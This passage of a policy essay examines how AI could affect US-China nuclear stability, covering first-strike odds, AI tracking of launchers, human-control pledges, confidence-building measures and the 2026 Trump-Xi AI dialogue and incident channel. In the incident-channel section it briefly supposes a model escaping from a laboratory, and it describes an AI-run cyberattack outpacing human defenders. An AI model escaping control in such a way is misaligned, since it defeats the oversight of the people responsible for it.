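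A splendid strike has to succeed against almost every target. If the United States attacked 100 Chinese launchers and had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher. Nobody can test such an attack in advance, and one mistake in the plan could leave many launchers intact.

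Chang's result is therefore better evidence that AI could greatly improve tracking than that an American president could count on a first strike. AI has improved enormously since 2021, but China's nuclear force has also grown. Horowitz's doubts depend partly on how fast the technology advances. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would take about 45 years to learn to do mathematical research. But Mythos found the attack on HAWK only nine years later. Forecasts about tracking could be just as wrong, though batteries and underwater communications may not improve as quickly as software.

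Chinese leaders could feel threatened just because they thought American leaders believed a strike would work, even if they didn't believe it themselves. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States has never fully accepted that an enemy's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War plans aimed to make nuclear war winnable. A Chinese official who read those plans would have some reason to worry.

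### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

Horowitz argues that governments use AI more dangerously when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept unreliable software because it is fast, while one that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to hand decisions to that software. Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most sensitive parts of the nuclear system, while Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has pursued an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. North Korea and Pakistan might also be tempted to take such risks.

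Chinese scholars' fears about American AI suggest that the Chinese government could be less confident than the American one, and therefore more willing to take risks. Autocratic leaders may also like automation because it leaves fewer people who could disobey an order. But these leaders usually want tight control over their weapons, which gives them a reason to distrust automation. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the argument.

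The limited evidence about the United States is reassuring. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that using AI in nuclear command has both benefits and risks. They report that this use is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on protecting nuclear communications from hackers, for example, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work.

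The greater danger may come from conventional forces. Even if no government lets AI control nuclear weapons, AI that helps conventional missiles find nuclear launchers can make the other side less confident that it could retaliate. By Horowitz's reasoning, that side would then be more likely to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. If the United States wants China to avoid this, it has an interest in China feeling able to retaliate, though American planners may want to keep the option of destroying China's nuclear forces.

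### How people respond to a sudden lead

A series of RAND exercises provides some evidence about how officials might react to a breakthrough. Participants play the president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to a crisis caused by advanced AI. Rich Girven, who has written about the series, lists Cyber Surprise among its scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another, Two Moonshots.

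In Two Moonshots, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had to respond to a new AI that might match human abilities. Those who thought such an AI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give other officials a chance to object, so bypassing them removes a safeguard against acting on a mistaken belief.

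This is unusually direct evidence that such beliefs affect decisions, but an aggressive response isn't necessarily a military attack. Participants who already favored bold action may also have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The advantage participants had in mind came from developing the technology first, not from striking first.

Kreps and colleagues' collection includes conflicting views about which period would be most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the time before such an AI arrives, when neither country knows how close the other is, so getting through it quickly might help. Miles Brundage thinks haste is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Karl Mueller argues that leaders who believed a rival could gain the ability to disarm them could attack to prevent it, even if gaining that ability were impossible.

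### Would leaders be too cautious to strike?

Fearon doubts that better odds would persuade a leader to plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, because the attack would be very complex and impossible to test, and the political gain would rarely justify the risk. He thinks a greater danger is that each side will come to fear a first strike by the other during an intense crisis or early in a war.

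Schelling's calculation shows how much this caution depends on leaders' beliefs. Suppose a nuclear first strike is worth 0.6 if it prevents retaliation and −10 if it doesn't, and being struck first is worth −11.

| Leader's estimate of the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation | Average value of striking first | Waiting is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 92% |
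| 50% | −4.7 | 48% |
| 90% | −0.46 | 12% |

Nuclear weapons make leaders cautious mainly when striking first wouldn't protect them. A leader who is sure the enemy will retaliate has almost no reason to strike, however frightening the crisis, but one who trusts AI to prevent retaliation might strike in response to a fairly small danger, because being struck first would be so terrible. Even a 12 percent chance of a nuclear attack is much higher than leaders would normally estimate in peacetime, but it might seem realistic once a war had begun.

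Distrust of untested systems strengthens this caution. Horowitz notes that fear of being unable to validate AI is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. The war in Ukraine also offers some reassurance. Trinkunas and Lin observe that drones, cyberattacks and precise long-range weapons have not yet led to nuclear escalation there. Ukraine's June 2025 attack destroyed bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia still had plenty of other ways to retaliate against a nuclear strike. China's nuclear force is smaller than Russia's, so losing part of it could be more alarming.

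Nuclear deterrence does less to prevent smaller attacks. Leaders who would never order a nuclear first strike might still approve jamming a satellite or launching a cyberattack on a port if they expected no nuclear response. In a Taiwan crisis, leaders are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to strike first against the sensors and networks that conventional forces need. The other side could still mistake such an attack for an attempt to disarm it.

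### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the statement a "valuable first step." The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The joint statement could ease fears of a launch by machine and so reduce each side's estimate of *q*, the chance that the other will attack. It doesn't reduce the value of striking first, since a human could still order a strike on launchers that AI had found. It also doesn't prevent a human from approving a launch because of a false alarm. Neither government can verify what software the other uses, so the statement changes beliefs only if leaders trust it. Horowitz adds that the governments least confident that they could retaliate may be the least willing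 to make such promises, though their promises would matter most.

### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz favors confidence-building measures, which are less formal than arms control and reduce the risk of an unintended war. They usually involve sharing information, allowing inspections, setting rules for military operations, or limiting how ready forces are to fight. Limits on readiness are the most likely to reduce a first-strike advantage. For example, a surprise attack would achieve less if both sides kept certain launchers or drones out of range. The other measures mostly help each side understand what the other is doing.

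One of Horowitz's suggestions is an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, based on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The two navies agreed to notify each other of certain activities and share information, and Horowitz thinks this slightly reduced the risk of an accidental conflict. The United States and China already discuss maritime incidents and could build on those talks.

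Suppose a software error causes an American drone boat to ram a Chinese patrol ship near Taiwan. Under such an agreement, the Americans could quickly report the fault and explain what the boat was supposed to do. But it is difficult to prove that software failed by accident, and a detailed explanation might reveal how the boat works or help the PLA improve its own. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. It would mainly create a procedure, and would change Beijing's beliefs only if Beijing had reason to trust the explanation.

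Unofficial dialogues, which Edelman credits with easing fears about AI and nuclear launches, address beliefs more directly. Experts can correct each other's mistakes more freely than diplomats can, but they don't command forces, and a leader under pressure may ignore them.

### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the September meeting in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence,"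 Trump's preferred term.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Before it, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

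The incident channel could help in a crisis if a model escaped from a laboratory or an AI-run cyberattack came from an unknown source. Either government could tell the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. But as with a report of a drone accident, a government planning a surprise attack would have a reason to say the same thing.

The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 may have produced a broader understanding, but the two sides describe it differently. Bessent said the presidents agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Its version covers AI in general and presents this as Xi's request, not as a rule both presidents accepted.

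Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but "major military actions" could mean almost anything. Shooting down a missile might count as one, and Golden Dome's designers expect to have too little time for a person to approve each shot. Officials may also want to relax the rule in wartime, so an understanding about human control is least likely to hold when leaders most need to rely on it. The US Army held an exercise about a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy's AI attacks military networks and adapts faster than human defenders arguably could. Afterward, the Army's chief cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, suggested to Breaking Defense and other reporters that "perhaps there's a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime.

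The talks may affect a crisis more through what the presidents say about Taiwan. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence," according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He has also held back a roughly $14 billion arms package for the island, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington is less likely to fight over Taiwan, they may be less afraid of an American first strike but more tempted to attack the island.

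Military officials are holding separate talks about crises. A working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on November 2 and 3, after the two governments agreed to speed up work on a memorandum on the subject. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, adds that in August Admiral Paparo met the general in charge of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan. The holders of these two posts had not talked in person for two years. These officers could pass on an important warning in a crisis, and they may learn something about each other before one begins.

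Both governments still have to keep the new channels open. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 to show its anger at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since. China might also suspend the new channels in a dispute over Taiwan.
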